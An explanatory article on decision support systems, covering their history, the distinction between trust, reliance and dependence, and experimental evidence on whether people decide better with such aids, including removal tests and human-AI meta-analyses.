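# Reliance on decision support systems: better decisions or dependence?

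## What does it mean to rely on a decision support system?

A decision support system (DSS), or aid, is software that supplies information, analysis or recommendations to a person who makes the final decision. The term dates from the business schools of the early 1970s and now covers both a spreadsheet that projects next year's cash flow and a hospital program that proposes a diagnosis. Experimenters have often, though by no means always, found that people make better decisions with such an aid. This may be because users come to understand the problem better, or because they rely on the tool and understand no more than before. The difference matters mainly when the tool is missing or wrong.

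In the mid-1960s, Michael Scott Morton, a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, built one of the earliest decision support systems. It helped managers at the American manufacturer Westinghouse decide how many washing machines and dryers to build each month. In *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers*, Scott Morton recalled that the schedule involved the production manager, the marketing manager and the president of the division. They had a large screen, a light pen and a keyboard. The system was experimental and very expensive, but Westinghouse backed it because a better schedule meant better profits.

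In a simpler version of the same job, a production manager has to decide how many dryers the factory will make next month. She enters the sales forecast and the stock on hand into a planning model and gets a recommendation of 4,000. She may send that figure to the factory, change the forecast and run the model again, or send 3,000 because a large retailer has just told her it is cutting its order. Her confidence that the model will help her is *trust*. Sending its figure is *reliance*. Sending 3,000 is an *intervention*, or *override*. The model is a decision support system because she decides the number in every case.

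### What the founders promised

Scott Morton first called his invention a "management decision system". Two colleagues then started a company under that name, so he switched to "decision support system", which also made it clearer that the idea applied to everyone, not only managers. According to Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, the new term first appeared in print in a 1971 article by Anthony Gorry and Scott Morton.

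That article sorted decisions by how much structure they have. It took its three phases of a decision from Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organisations decide. The phases are noticing that a decision is due, working out the options, and choosing. A decision is structured if someone can write down a procedure for every phase in advance. *A Review and Critique of DSS* (Konsynski, Stohr and McGee, 1992) quotes the article's example, a standard formula for how much stock to reorder. A computer can take over such a decision completely. In a semi-structured decision, at least one phase can't be reduced to a procedure, so someone has to use judgement.

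Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, distinguished decisions that could be left to computers from those that also needed a manager. He was content for computers to keep running refineries and approving customers' credit, as they already did. Production planning, he argued, was too ambiguous to hand over entirely, but a manager's unaided intuition left room for improvement. He expected the manager and the machine together to do better than either alone, with the manager free to override the system whenever that seemed right. Keen and Scott Morton made the same argument more generally in *Decision Support Systems*, the 1978 textbook that brought the idea into business schools. They expected the benefit to come from extending the range and capability of managers' decision processes where the manager's judgement remained essential.

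Scott Morton illustrated the promise of decision support with chess, at a time when no program could seriously challenge a good player. He imagined a computer that would support the player instead of replacing him. It would supply great opening moves from a database and take over the endgame, searching it exhaustively. In the middle game it would only point out obvious moves and pitfalls, and respond when the player tried out a "what if". He thought many players' chess would very likely improve substantially.

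Chess players who used a decision support system to try out moves in the middle game and to play their endgames would very probably win more games, though they would not necessarily become better players. Seeing where different moves lead in the middle game could teach them a good deal. But if the system played every endgame, they would get no practice at endgames.

Researchers never agreed on which of these was the goal. Konsynski and colleagues collected ten attributes that various writers had considered essential to a DSS and judged only two necessary: that it supports decision makers without replacing them, and that it serves semi-structured or unstructured decisions. "Facilitates learning" was among the other eight. But they noted that some writers, including Peter Keen, insisted that a DSS must support learning, and that some considered learning its main benefit. Writers could therefore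 disagree about whether a system that taught its users nothing had succeeded.

The founders of the field worried that managers would neglect decision support. John Little of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a 1970 article by complaining that managers "practically never use" the models that management scientists build for them. Konsynski and colleagues count that article as one of the field's two founding papers. Scott Morton was reacting in part to a professor who had argued that managers should never touch a computer terminal. In 2007 he still thought that firms rarely used decision support effectively.

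With each new kind of tool, decision support software has taken on more of the work that a user might otherwise have learned from. Large firms had computerised planning models by the 1970s. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program invented by Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston in 1978, let managers build their own models on a personal computer and inspect every formula. Expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, also recommended an action. MYCIN, for example, was developed at Stanford University and helped physicians diagnose blood diseases. Konsynski and colleagues observed that builders of expert systems would have preferred to replace the decision maker, but ended up supporting one because the problems proved too hard. Machine-learning systems then replaced hand-written rules with predictions computed from patterns in past data, often with no reasoning that a user could follow.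 Conversational AI assistants now take a question in ordinary language and return a whole analysis with a recommendation. They count as decision support as long as a person decides what to do with the answer.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways of getting it wrong

Reliance on a decision support system is the behaviour of using its output or leaving a task to it, whatever one's attitude towards it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help one reach a goal in an uncertain situation. The uncertainty is essential, since a manager who could check the system's figure on the spot would not need to trust it.

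People's opinions of a system and their use of it usually go together, and researchers have modelled how one leads to the other, but the two don't always match. A manager who thinks poorly of the planning model may still send its figure every month because time is short, or because the division president likes to see the model used. Another may think highly of it but plan by hand because she enjoys the work. A questionnaire about their opinions would give the wrong idea of whether either manager uses the model. *Help that is not recognized* (2012) raises the related possibility that users' opinions of decision support systems are a poor guide to how well they perform with them. If so, people can reject an aid that would have helped them, which the paper terms "harmful neglect".

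Whether reliance is good or bad depends on whether the system is right. Suppose the model's data do not include the retailer's cut, so that 4,000 is too many. A manager who sends 4,000 has *over-relied*, because she followed the system when it was wrong. If there was no cut and 4,000 was correct, but she sent 3,000 on a hunch, she has *under-relied*, because she rejected the system when it was right. *Appropriate reliance* means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and following only the correct advice. This is different from moderate use, since a manager who tossed a coin each month to decide whether to follow the model would regularly make both errors.

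*Automation bias*, a narrower idea than over-reliance, is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available evidence. If the manager had the retailer's message about the cut and sent 4,000 anyway, automation bias is a plausible explanation. If nobody had told her about the cut, she still followed a wrong recommendation, but she had no contrary evidence to neglect. The outcome is the same, but in the first case she needs to weigh what she knows, while in the second she needs better information.

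All of this assumes that someone can tell when the system was wrong, which is easier in a laboratory than in a factory. An experimenter can plant an error and count how many people follow it. A production manager finds out only after six weeks that unsold dryers are piling up, and even then may not know whether the recommendation was bad or was based on a reasonable forecast in a month when sales happened to be low.

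### Three meanings of dependence

Complaints that a DSS makes people "dependent" run together three conditions that differ in what has happened to the person.

In the mildest form of reliance, a person performs well only while the aid is there. A short-sighted driver relies on glasses in this sense, though they have not weakened his eyesight. A manager may produce excellent schedules with a scheduling model and ordinary ones without it, because no one can compare thousands of possible schedules in their head.

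A person can also fail to learn what she would otherwise have learned. A newcomer who receives the planning model on her first day and accepts its figures for a year may know more about dryer sales at the end of the year than at the start. But a colleague who spent that year planning by hand, making mistakes and finding out why, may know a good deal more than she does. The newcomer could not see this loss from her own history, because she would have to compare what she learned with what she would have learned without the model.

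*Skill loss*, or deskilling, is a decline in an ability that a person already had, caused by leaving its exercise to a system. A planner who worked by hand for ten years and then used the model for five may no longer be able to do what he once did. Beginners have no skill to lose, but they are the most at risk of failing to learn it.

These differences affect which safeguards work. A backup copy of the model helps a manager who performs well only while she has it, but it doesn't help a newcomer who is expected to learn to spot the model's errors.

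### Why performance with the aid cannot tell them apart

In an invented example, four managers each score 60 out of 100 on the quality of their schedules before they get the planning model. After a year with it, all four score 80. Then the firm withdraws the model. A fifth manager, who also started at 60, has planned by hand throughout and has reached 68 through practice alone.

| Manager | Before the aid | With the aid | After removal | What happened |
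|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60 | 80 | 74 | Learned more than practice alone would have taught her |
| Omar | 60 | 80 | 68 | Learned as much as he would have without the aid |
| Helen | 60 | 80 | 63 | Learned less than she would have without the aid |
| Piet | 60 | 80 | 52 | Lost skill that he had before |

Anyone who looked only at performance with the aid would see four identical successes. The removal score separates them. Write *W* for a manager's score with the aid, *R* for the score after removal, and *C* for the score of the comparison manager who never had it. The gain from the aid then splits into two parts:

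*W* − *C* = (*W* − *R*) + (*R* − *C*)

*W* − *R* is the *reliance effect*, the part of the gain that disappears when the aid is removed. *R* − *C* is the *development effect*, the part that stays because the user has learned. The total gain is 12 points for everybody in the table. Ruth's gain consists of 6 points of reliance and 6 of development, while Omar's is all reliance. Helen's reliance effect is 17 points, larger than the whole gain, because her development effect is minus 5. She learned less in the year with the model than she would have in a year by hand. Piet's development effect is minus 16, of which 8 points are learning he missed and 8 are ability he had at the start and lost.

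In a *removal test*, researchers give people an aid, withdraw it and measure how they perform without it. The scores after removal are not enough to interpret the table. Helen's 63 looks like a small improvement unless it is set against the comparison manager's score, and nobody could tell whether Piet had lost a skill or never had it without the scores from before the aid. Timing also matters, because someone who has just lost a familiar tool may do badly for a week while working out a new routine. Researchers who tested during that week would mistake the disruption for a lack of ability.

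Scores earned with the aid also don't show whether a manager checks each recommendation or just copies it. When the model is right, both kinds of manager send the same figures to the factory and get the same score. The difference shows only when a recommendation is wrong, which rarely happens with a reliable system.

Early experimenters nevertheless measured performance with the aid in place, usually by giving a DSS to one of two groups and comparing their results. Sharda, Barr and McDonnell (1988), in *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, did this over eight weeks with teams of three students who ran simulated companies in a business strategy course. This design measures *W* and *C* but not *R*. Nine years later, Barr and Sharda (1997), in *Effectiveness of decision support systems*, measured *R* by taking the aid away. Still, a firm whose planning model is always available and seldom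 wrong will care first about *W* − *C*, because that difference affects its current costs.

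## Do people decide better with decision support?

People generally decide better with an aid than without one. The early experiments were too small and too loosely controlled to settle the question, but hundreds of later experiments show an improvement on average. When the aid can reach a decision by itself, however, the person and the aid together do worse on average than the better of the two would do alone.

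### The business game experiments

*Decision Support System Effectiveness*, by Sharda, Barr and McDonnell, includes a review of the laboratory evidence. *How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2001) counts eleven studies in that review. Six found that people performed better with a DSS, four found no difference, and one found that they performed worse. This count gives small studies the same weight as large ones, and the studies that found no difference may have had too few participants to detect one.

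The studies also tested very different things. *The Impact of Decision Support Systems* (Affisco and Chanin, 1990) describes several of them. Goslar, Green and Hughes gave 43 sales and marketing staff from nineteen companies a marketing problem, and access to a DSS made no significant difference to their performance. However, trained intermediaries operated the system for them. Cats-Baril and Huber had business students plan their careers using rules of thumb. The rules improved the plans as much on paper as on a computer, which suggests that the software added little.

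Sharda and his co-authors suggested that the record might be mixed because a DSS does not generally improve decisions, or because the experiments were flawed. The experiments may have lacked hard measures of decision quality, measured performance only once, or given people a system they barely understood and could hardly use to try out alternatives.

They designed their own eight-week experiment with student teams to avoid these faults. Each team made eight quarterly decisions in a simulation called The Executive Game. Teams in one section of the course had a financial planning model that the experimenters had built, while teams in the other section had no DSS.

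The teams with the DSS had higher net earnings, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce. Their profits also varied less, which a firm may value as much as a higher average. They took longer to decide at first, but after the third week the two sections took about the same time. Their advantage in earnings also took time to appear. The DSS teams reported considering more alternatives and feeling more confident, but neither difference was statistically significant. Affisco and Chanin left out this lack of significance when they summarised the experiment two years later. The omission matters because trying out more alternatives was supposed to be one of the main ways a DSS helps.

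The main weakness of this design is that one whole course section got the DSS and another did not. If the first section happened to have stronger students or a more enthusiastic instructor, its teams would have earned more even without the DSS. Adding teams would not solve the problem, because there would still be only one section with the DSS and one without.

Keys, Burns and colleagues (1986) had already run into this difficulty in *Performance and Attitudinal Affects of a Decision Support Package*. They compared two class sections that used electronic worksheets in a business game with two that did the calculations by hand. The teams with worksheets earned a higher return on investment in every quarter, though the difference was significant only in two quarters and over the whole game. But three professors taught the four sections, using different textbooks and different rules for grading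 the game. The sections also differed in their share of women and in how long students had worked part-time. When Keys and colleagues compared only the two sections that shared a professor, the difference was significant in one quarter and overall. They called the result inconclusive and recommended that the next experiment use one instructor and spread the teams across classes.

Affisco and Chanin tried twice to repeat the Sharda result in a different game. In the first attempt, published in 1989, twenty teams played for two simulated years, and half of them received a DSS at the start of the second year. The DSS made no significant difference to their financial results. However, each team had only thirty minutes at a computer per session, far too little to run the whole system, and nobody had taught the students how its models worked. Wolfe and Gregg added that most teams would have settled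 on a strategy by the end of the first year, so a new tool then may have been more of a burden than a help.

The second attempt, in 1990, corrected much of this. Sixteen teams of about four students played for two years, and eight of them had spreadsheets for ordering raw materials and scheduling production from the start. These eight teams were trained and had to hand in a printout from the system with every decision. They did no better than the others in the first year, but in the second their manufacturing costs were significantly lower. Their earnings were also higher relative to the cost of the goods they sold, although chance would produce a difference that large about 8 times in 100, more than the 5 researchers usually accept.

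Two of the control teams later admitted that they had built their own spreadsheets outside class and had kept quiet because they feared a penalty. The researchers' notes showed that two of the DSS teams had run the system only to satisfy the instructor and had worked out their decisions with pencil and paper. When Affisco and Chanin swapped these four teams between the groups and repeated the analysis, the difference in manufacturing costs was no longer significant. Only the earnings measure still favoured the teams with a DSS.

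Neither version of the analysis is satisfactory. The first counts two teams as unaided although they had an aid. The second compares teams that chose to use a spreadsheet with teams that chose not to, and students who build a spreadsheet without being asked might well have done better anyway. The home-made spreadsheets also dealt mostly with finance and marketing, which may be why counting those teams as aided weakened the result for manufacturing costs.

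In both the Sharda experiment and the second Affisco and Chanin experiment, the benefit came late. The teams may have needed time to learn the tool, or they may have been using it to learn how the business worked. Only in the second case should the benefit last after the tool is removed. Barr and Sharda later tested whether it does.

The control teams' secret use of spreadsheets also showed that it was becoming hard to find people who worked without an aid. Lilien and colleagues thought it was unrealistic to compare a DSS with no aid at all, and in their own experiment they gave everyone the same data and Excel.

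### How much the aid's accuracy matters

The studies discussed so far tested whatever DSS the experimenters had available. Studies in marketing had also produced conflicting results. Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin reported in 1979 that a model for setting advertising budgets led to poorer decisions, while McIntyre reported in 1982 that models of this kind could improve them. Van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga (1996) suspected that the quality of the system made a difference, so they varied it in *The impact of the quality of a marketing decision support system*.

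In one experiment, 120 master's students, split at random into six groups, each ran the marketing of a simulated company with two brands for four periods. They set prices, advertising, production and the size of the sales force, aiming to maximise market share. Every student faced the same four programmed competitors, so no student's success could come at another's expense. A third of the students had no aid. The rest had a system that predicted the outcome of any plan they typed in, and they could try as many plans as they liked. Its forecasts were off by an average of 23% for some students and 3% for others. Half of the students in each condition also worked under time pressure.

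| Average market share | Low time pressure | High time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Aid with 23% error | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| Aid with 3% error | 26.0% | 21.6% |

Across both time conditions, the less accurate aid added about 2.4 percentage points of market share and the more accurate one about 5.3. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to what a firm could have expected at the time, since the less accurate aid's error of 23% was close to the average that an earlier study had found for 24 common forecasting methods. But the evidence for that gain is weaker. The more accurate aid clearly beat the less accurate one (*p* = 0.008), while the less accurate aid beat no aid with *p* = 0.021. This narrowly misses the stricter threshold that van Bruggen and colleagues applied because they were making three comparisons, which is 0.017 under the usual 5% standard.

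The table also suggests that accuracy helps mainly when people have time to use it. The more accurate aid improved results by almost 5 points more than the other under low time pressure and by about 1 point more under high. Van Bruggen and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant and concluded that time pressure did not change the effect of quality. With twenty students in each group, though, the experiment may have been too small to detect it. They also acknowledged that students with an aid received more information than students without one, so some of the benefit may have come from the information itself.

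### Better than the person, or better than the system?

None of these experiments measured how the aid would have done alone, and it would make little sense to test most of the aids that way because they don't produce a decision. A planning model can predict what will happen if the price goes up, but someone has to choose the price. By contrast, researchers can score a diagnostic system alone if it recommends a diagnosis.

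The experiments above tested whether *W*, the score with the aid, is greater than *C*, the score without it. A second standard also compares *W* with *A*, the score of the system alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it "human augmentation" when *W* is greater than *C*, and "human-AI synergy" when *W* is greater than both *C* and *A*. Suppose a production manager scores 60 alone, her planning model scores 90 alone, and she scores 80 when she uses it. The model raises her score by 20 points, but the firm would score 10 points higher if it used the model alone.

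When a system is more accurate than the people who use it, they can easily decide better with it than without it. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, they could do so by accepting every piece of advice, and it would then be unclear why they were involved at all. A person may still be needed because the law requires a human decision or because the system ignores something that matters, such as a patient's wishes. In those cases, the useful comparison is between people's decisions with and without the system. But a firm that is free to automate a decision needs to know how well the system does alone.

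Vaccaro and colleagues collected every suitable experiment they could find from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The 106 experiments gave 370 results, which they expressed as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people without it, with an average *g* of 0.64, a medium to large effect. But on average they did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.23.

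That second comparison is somewhat harsh, because the researchers know afterwards which of the two did better, while a firm often has to choose beforehand. They also left out tasks that a person or a system can't do alone, where combining the two may be most useful.

The average also combines opposite results. The combination did better than either humans or AI alone when the humans were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was to identify birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

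People could do better with the system on the bird pictures because a person and a system can make mistakes on different pictures. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the birds, so the 90% people reached with the system would have been most of the possible improvement. The same calculation gives 88% for the hotel reviews, and people fell far short of that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer or the system's. People who are poor at the task reject good advice, and nothing corrected these mistakes because people had the final say in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis.

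If this is right, telling people which of the system's answers are doubtful should help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of this with several AI systems that were all correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more likely people were to score higher with the AI than either they or the AI scored alone, and the larger the margin. The better aid in the van Bruggen experiment was the more accurate one, but these systems differed in usefulness even though they were equally accurate.

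The kind of task also mattered. When people chose among a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). For creative tasks such as writing a text or producing an image, it did somewhat better (*g* = 0.19), though this estimate rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how people divide the work. Someone writing a report can supply the ideas and leave the routine passages to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task from the start.

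### Results with generative AI

Most of the systems in that meta-analysis were older ones that classified or predicted. Generative AI, which produces text, images or whole analyses on request, might give different results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, with almost no overlap in the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The ranges of uncertainty around −0.35 and the earlier −0.23 overlap, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown.

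The second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had measured how the AI performed by itself. Most of this literature therefore can't show whether the human contribution helped. In the first comparison, smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits. This pattern can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true average may be below 0.53. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the systems in it are probably older than the ones people use now.

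*AutoAnalysis* is also unusual because AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers, judging whether they qualified and extracting the numbers. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system, from a different developer, agreed with the first on 90% of initial screening decisions and 83% of final ones, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their own checks were small and that different models may make the same errors. Still, the overall result matches the one they obtained by hand for older systems.

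In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot serves managers better than a dashboard. They recruited 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Some got a dashboard with charts and filters, while others could question a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Both tools gave access to the same simulated factory data. The managers worked through three tasks of increasing difficulty, the first of which was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

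| Task | Accuracy: chatbot | Accuracy: dashboard | Time: chatbot | Time: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Overall, neither the chatbot nor the dashboard was reliably more accurate or faster. The chatbot saved time on the easy task, and managers found it less demanding to use, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Its accuracy lead of about 8 points on the easy task shrank too, and in a further check Figliè and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy on any single task. They think a chatbot makes it easy to find a single fact, while a dashboard keeps many facts in view for comparison. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the managers may also have been getting used to the dashboard.

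The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's. On the hard task, accuracy was around 50% with either tool. The results don't show how much either tool helped, because no group worked without one and the researchers did not score the chatbot by itself. The experiment compares two kinds of decision support, which is often the choice a firm has.

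The missing synergy may also have a more hopeful explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of the experiments lacked features that would help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether a decision had been right. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to trust the AI. The experiments that did provide it showed somewhat more synergy. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with a positive result when people also got feedback and a negative one when they did not. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so these comparisons can't prove that feedback was the cause.

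## What did Barr and Sharda find when they took the system away?

Barr and Sharda found that people made better decisions with a decision support system, but that the improvement "may be due to reliance" on the system rather than a better understanding of the problem. Unlike in their 1988 experiment with McDonnell, they took the system away to see how much of the improvement remained.

### Two ways to a better decision

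Lilien and colleagues describe several ways a DSS can teach its users. Users may have to formulate a problem more clearly to put it into the system. The system can lead them to alternatives they had not thought of and let them compare the likely results before they commit. If they use it repeatedly, they may also notice patterns. For example, a production manager who has tried forty schedules in her planning model may notice that overtime nearly always costs more than building up stock in advance, and she will still know this when she no longer has the model.

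Users can also get a better decision without learning anything about the problem. Lilien and colleagues describe a decision maker who thinks the problem through as usual, concludes that "the DSS knows best" and adopts its recommendation, which makes her decision as good as the system's.

### Adding the aid and taking it away

In the abstract of their 1997 paper, Barr and Sharda describe an "add-on and take-away" design. Adding an aid partway through shows how much it helps people who already know the task, and removing it shows how much of the improvement they keep.

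Barr and Sharda report that the DSS improved decisions after they controlled for task familiarity. This control is necessary because people get better at a task by doing it. If a team receives a DSS in the fifth round of a business game and does better than in the fourth, the improvement may come from the DSS or from another round of practice. Practice also makes it harder to see the effect of removing the DSS, because by then the team has gained experience that can make up for some of the loss.

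### Separating learning from reliance

An invented example shows how a removal test separates what users have learned from what the aid does for them. The scores and letters do not come from Barr and Sharda. Two groups of planners each play three rounds of a production game. One group never has an aid, and the other has one only in the second round.

| | Round 1: no aid | Round 2: one group has the aid | Round 3: no aid |
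|---|---|---|---|
| Never aided | 100 | 110 | 115 |
| Aided in round 2 | 100 | 125 | 114 |

The example of Ruth, Omar, Helen and Piet used a single comparison score of 68, as if the manager who planned by hand had stopped improving. Here the control group keeps improving, so each comparison needs the control score from the same round. Write *W* for the aided group's score with the aid and *R* for its score after removal, as before. Write *C*₂ and *C*₃ for the control group's scores in rounds 2 and 3. Then:

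- The gain from the aid is *G* = *W* − *C*₂ = 125 − 110 = 15.
- The part that users retain, the development effect, is *D* = *R* − *C*₃ = 114 − 115 = −1.
- The reliance effect is *G* − *D* = 15 − (−1) = 16.

The control group gained 15 points through practice alone, so the aided planners' rise from 100 to 114 is not evidence that they learned from the aid.

The 11-point fall from 125 to 114 is also misleading because it understates the reliance effect. The control group gained another 5 points between rounds 2 and 3, so the aided planners would have scored 130 in round 3 if they had kept their whole advantage. They scored 16 points less than that.

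If users scored 130 in round 3, *D* would equal *G*. They would have kept the whole gain, and the firm could take the aid away without loss. If they scored 120, then like Ruth they would have kept only part of the gain, 5 of the 15 points. If they scored about 115, *D* would be close to zero and the whole gain would have depended on having the aid, as it did for Omar. If they scored 105, *D* would be −10 and, like Helen and Piet, they would have done worse than if they had never had the aid.

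Barr and Sharda's two findings are consistent with a positive *G* and a *D* close to zero. The −1 in the example is also close to zero, so it doesn't justify concluding that the aid harmed anyone's ability.

### Would the gain have stayed the same?

The calculation of the reliance effect in the example assumes that the aided planners, who were 15 points ahead in round 2, would still have been 15 points ahead in round 3 if they had kept the aid. Nobody observed this, because the planners no longer had the aid in round 3.

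The lead might have shrunk even if the planners had kept the aid. The control group gained 10 points between the first two rounds and only 5 between the next two, which is common when people practise a task, and planners already scoring 125 may have even less room to improve. If they would have scored 123 in round 3 with the aid, a lead of 8 points, then losing it lowered their score by 9 points rather than 16. The lead might also have grown as they became better at using the aid. If they would have scored 135, losing it lowered their score by 21 points.

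The real experiments give no reason to expect a constant lead. In both the 1988 experiment and the second Affisco and Chanin experiment, the benefit took time to appear. In one experiment in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), by contrast, people made a series of choices about mortgages and road trips, with or without a decision aid. Those with the aid showed more foresight from the start, and their lead did not change detectably over the trials in either task.

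The paper's conclusion that the aid did not limit learning is slightly too strong, because the aided participants were compared with the others only while they had the aid. They may have stayed ahead because the aid kept doing part of the work, and their scores without it might have shown a different pattern.

*D* does not depend on this assumption, since it compares two groups that are both working without an aid in the same round. A researcher who only wants to know whether people learned anything extra can therefore use *D* alone. To measure the reliance effect properly, she needs another group that keeps the aid throughout. If that group scores 123 in round 3 and the group that lost the aid scores 114, losing the aid lowered scores by 9 points, and she does not have to guess what people would have scored if they had kept it.

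### Withdrawal changes more than the support

Some of the fall in people's scores after an aid is removed may come from the disruption of losing a familiar routine. Introducing an aid can also be disruptive, as Wolfe and Gregg suggested about the first Affisco and Chanin experiment. A study that adds an aid and then takes it away can therefore underestimate the gain from having the aid and overestimate the loss from removing it.

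Testing people again a few weeks later helps, but it isn't conclusive. If their scores recover, the disruption may have passed, or they may have learned in those weeks what they failed to learn while they had the aid. A better comparison would be with people who switch to an equally good aid, because they also have to change their routine but still have support. If their scores hardly fall, disruption is a poor explanation for a large fall among people who lose the aid.

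It also matters whether people know the aid will be removed. Expecting to lose a planning model in two weeks gives students a good reason to learn how it works and copy down its most useful results. An announced removal may therefore show how much people can learn from an aid when they try, while an unannounced one is closer to what happens when a firm's system fails. The two tests could give quite different values of *D* for the same aid.

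Researchers also have to make sure that people work without an aid. Teams that have just lost a spreadsheet have even more reason to build one in secret than Affisco and Chanin's two control teams had, and they know better what to build. If they built one, their scores would stay high after the removal.

Rebuilding the planning model from memory isn't obviously cheating. Students who can do it must understand a good deal about the model, and probably about the business as well. Their firm would be well protected if the model's supplier went bankrupt. But a researcher can't use their scores to measure how well they decide with pencil and paper.

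### Problems with business games

Business games add another difficulty because the simulated companies carry stock, cash and machinery from one quarter to the next. If a team uses its DSS to choose a good mix of machines in the first year and then loses the DSS, it still has the machines in the second year. Its costs may stay low even if nobody on the team could explain why the mix was good, and the test would then show a development effect where there was none. An early mistake can hide a real development effect, because a team that followed a poor forecast and built too large a factory will keep paying for it, however much it has learned since.

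Giving every team a new, identical company after the system was taken away would deal with this, but it would also remove some of the situations in which experience helps most, such as deciding what to do with a company that is already in trouble.

Conditions in the game may also change, with the market growing or a recession beginning in the same quarter that the DSS is removed. A control group protects the comparison only if the change affects both groups equally. A recession may make decisions harder in a way that the DSS was good at handling, so the gain from the DSS would have been larger that quarter. Measuring that larger gain would require a group that keeps the DSS, in addition to the control group.

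In many games the teams also compete with one another. Affisco and Chanin put four teams with a DSS and four teams without one into each simulated industry, so one group could gain at the other's expense. Suppose an aid lets its users take 5 points of market share from teams without it. The gap between the groups is then 10 points, twice what the users gained. When the aid is removed, the control teams may recover because their rivals have become weaker. Van Bruggen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every student the same programmed competitors.

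Team scores don't show which members learned. Affisco and Chanin made sure that every team with a DSS had at least one member who already knew Lotus 1-2-3, the spreadsheet program the DSS ran on. That student may have learned the production schedule well while the others mostly read the printouts, and the team could then do well without the DSS because of that one student. A firm with such a team would lose most of that knowledge if it moved that person to another department.

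Students also have more left to learn than experienced managers. Newcomers to production planning can learn a great deal from a good model, while a manager with twenty years in the job may have nothing left to learn from it. A *D* close to zero would therefore be a disappointing result for the students, but for the manager it might only reflect what she already knew.

### Too little time and too few teams

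Users can't learn much about a business from a tool that they are still learning to operate. In *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, the teams with a DSS took longer to decide than the other teams for the first three weeks. If the researchers had taken the DSS away in the fourth week, those teams would have had hardly any time to use it comfortably. A *D* close to zero at that point would show that they had not learned much yet, but not that they never would.

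Feedback may also be slow. Lilien and colleagues point out that managers who divide up a budget can rarely compare the results with what a different division would have achieved. A DSS user who never finds out whether her plan was better than the alternatives has few chances to learn from it, however long she has the system.

Reliance is also hard to establish in a small experiment, because it often shows up as the absence of a difference between groups. If the formerly aided group does no better than the control group after the system is removed, the users may have learned nothing extra, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

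The invented scores show how serious this can be. Suppose that there are eight teams in each group, as in the second Affisco and Chanin experiment, and that the scores of individual teams have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then:

20 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 10 points

With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval extends about 21 points either side of the estimate, so for *D* = −1 it runs from about −22 to 20. Users may have kept the entire gain of 15 points, or they may have become much worse at planning. To narrow the interval to about 5 points either side, the researcher would need 128 teams of four in each group, or more than a thousand students in total.

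To show a reliance effect, a researcher has to test *G* − *D* itself. It is not enough that the gain was statistically significant with the aid and not significant without it. Suppose that, in an experiment of the same size, *G* is 24 and *D* is 14. The gain is significant, because 24 is more than 21, and the retained part is not. But the difference between them is only 10 points. If a team's scores in one round are moderately correlated with its scores in the next, the standard error of that difference is also about 10 points. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that users lost anything when the aid was removed.

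### What "may" leaves open

Barr and Sharda wrote that the improvement "may" be due to reliance. Some reasons for caution would remain even in a large, well-run experiment. One is that performance without an aid is an imperfect measure of understanding. In the game that Affisco and Chanin used, each team made about thirty-five decisions every quarter. Students might learn from a DSS exactly how production, stock and cash affect each other, but still not have time to do all the sums by hand. Their scores would fall when they lost the DSS, even though they understood the business better than before.

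A researcher could test understanding more directly by asking people who have used the DSS what will happen to costs if the factory adds a second shift, or by showing them a schedule with a mistake in it to see whether they notice. People who do well on these tests but badly in the game would understand the business but lack the system's speed at calculation. Those who do badly on both would have learned little about the business.

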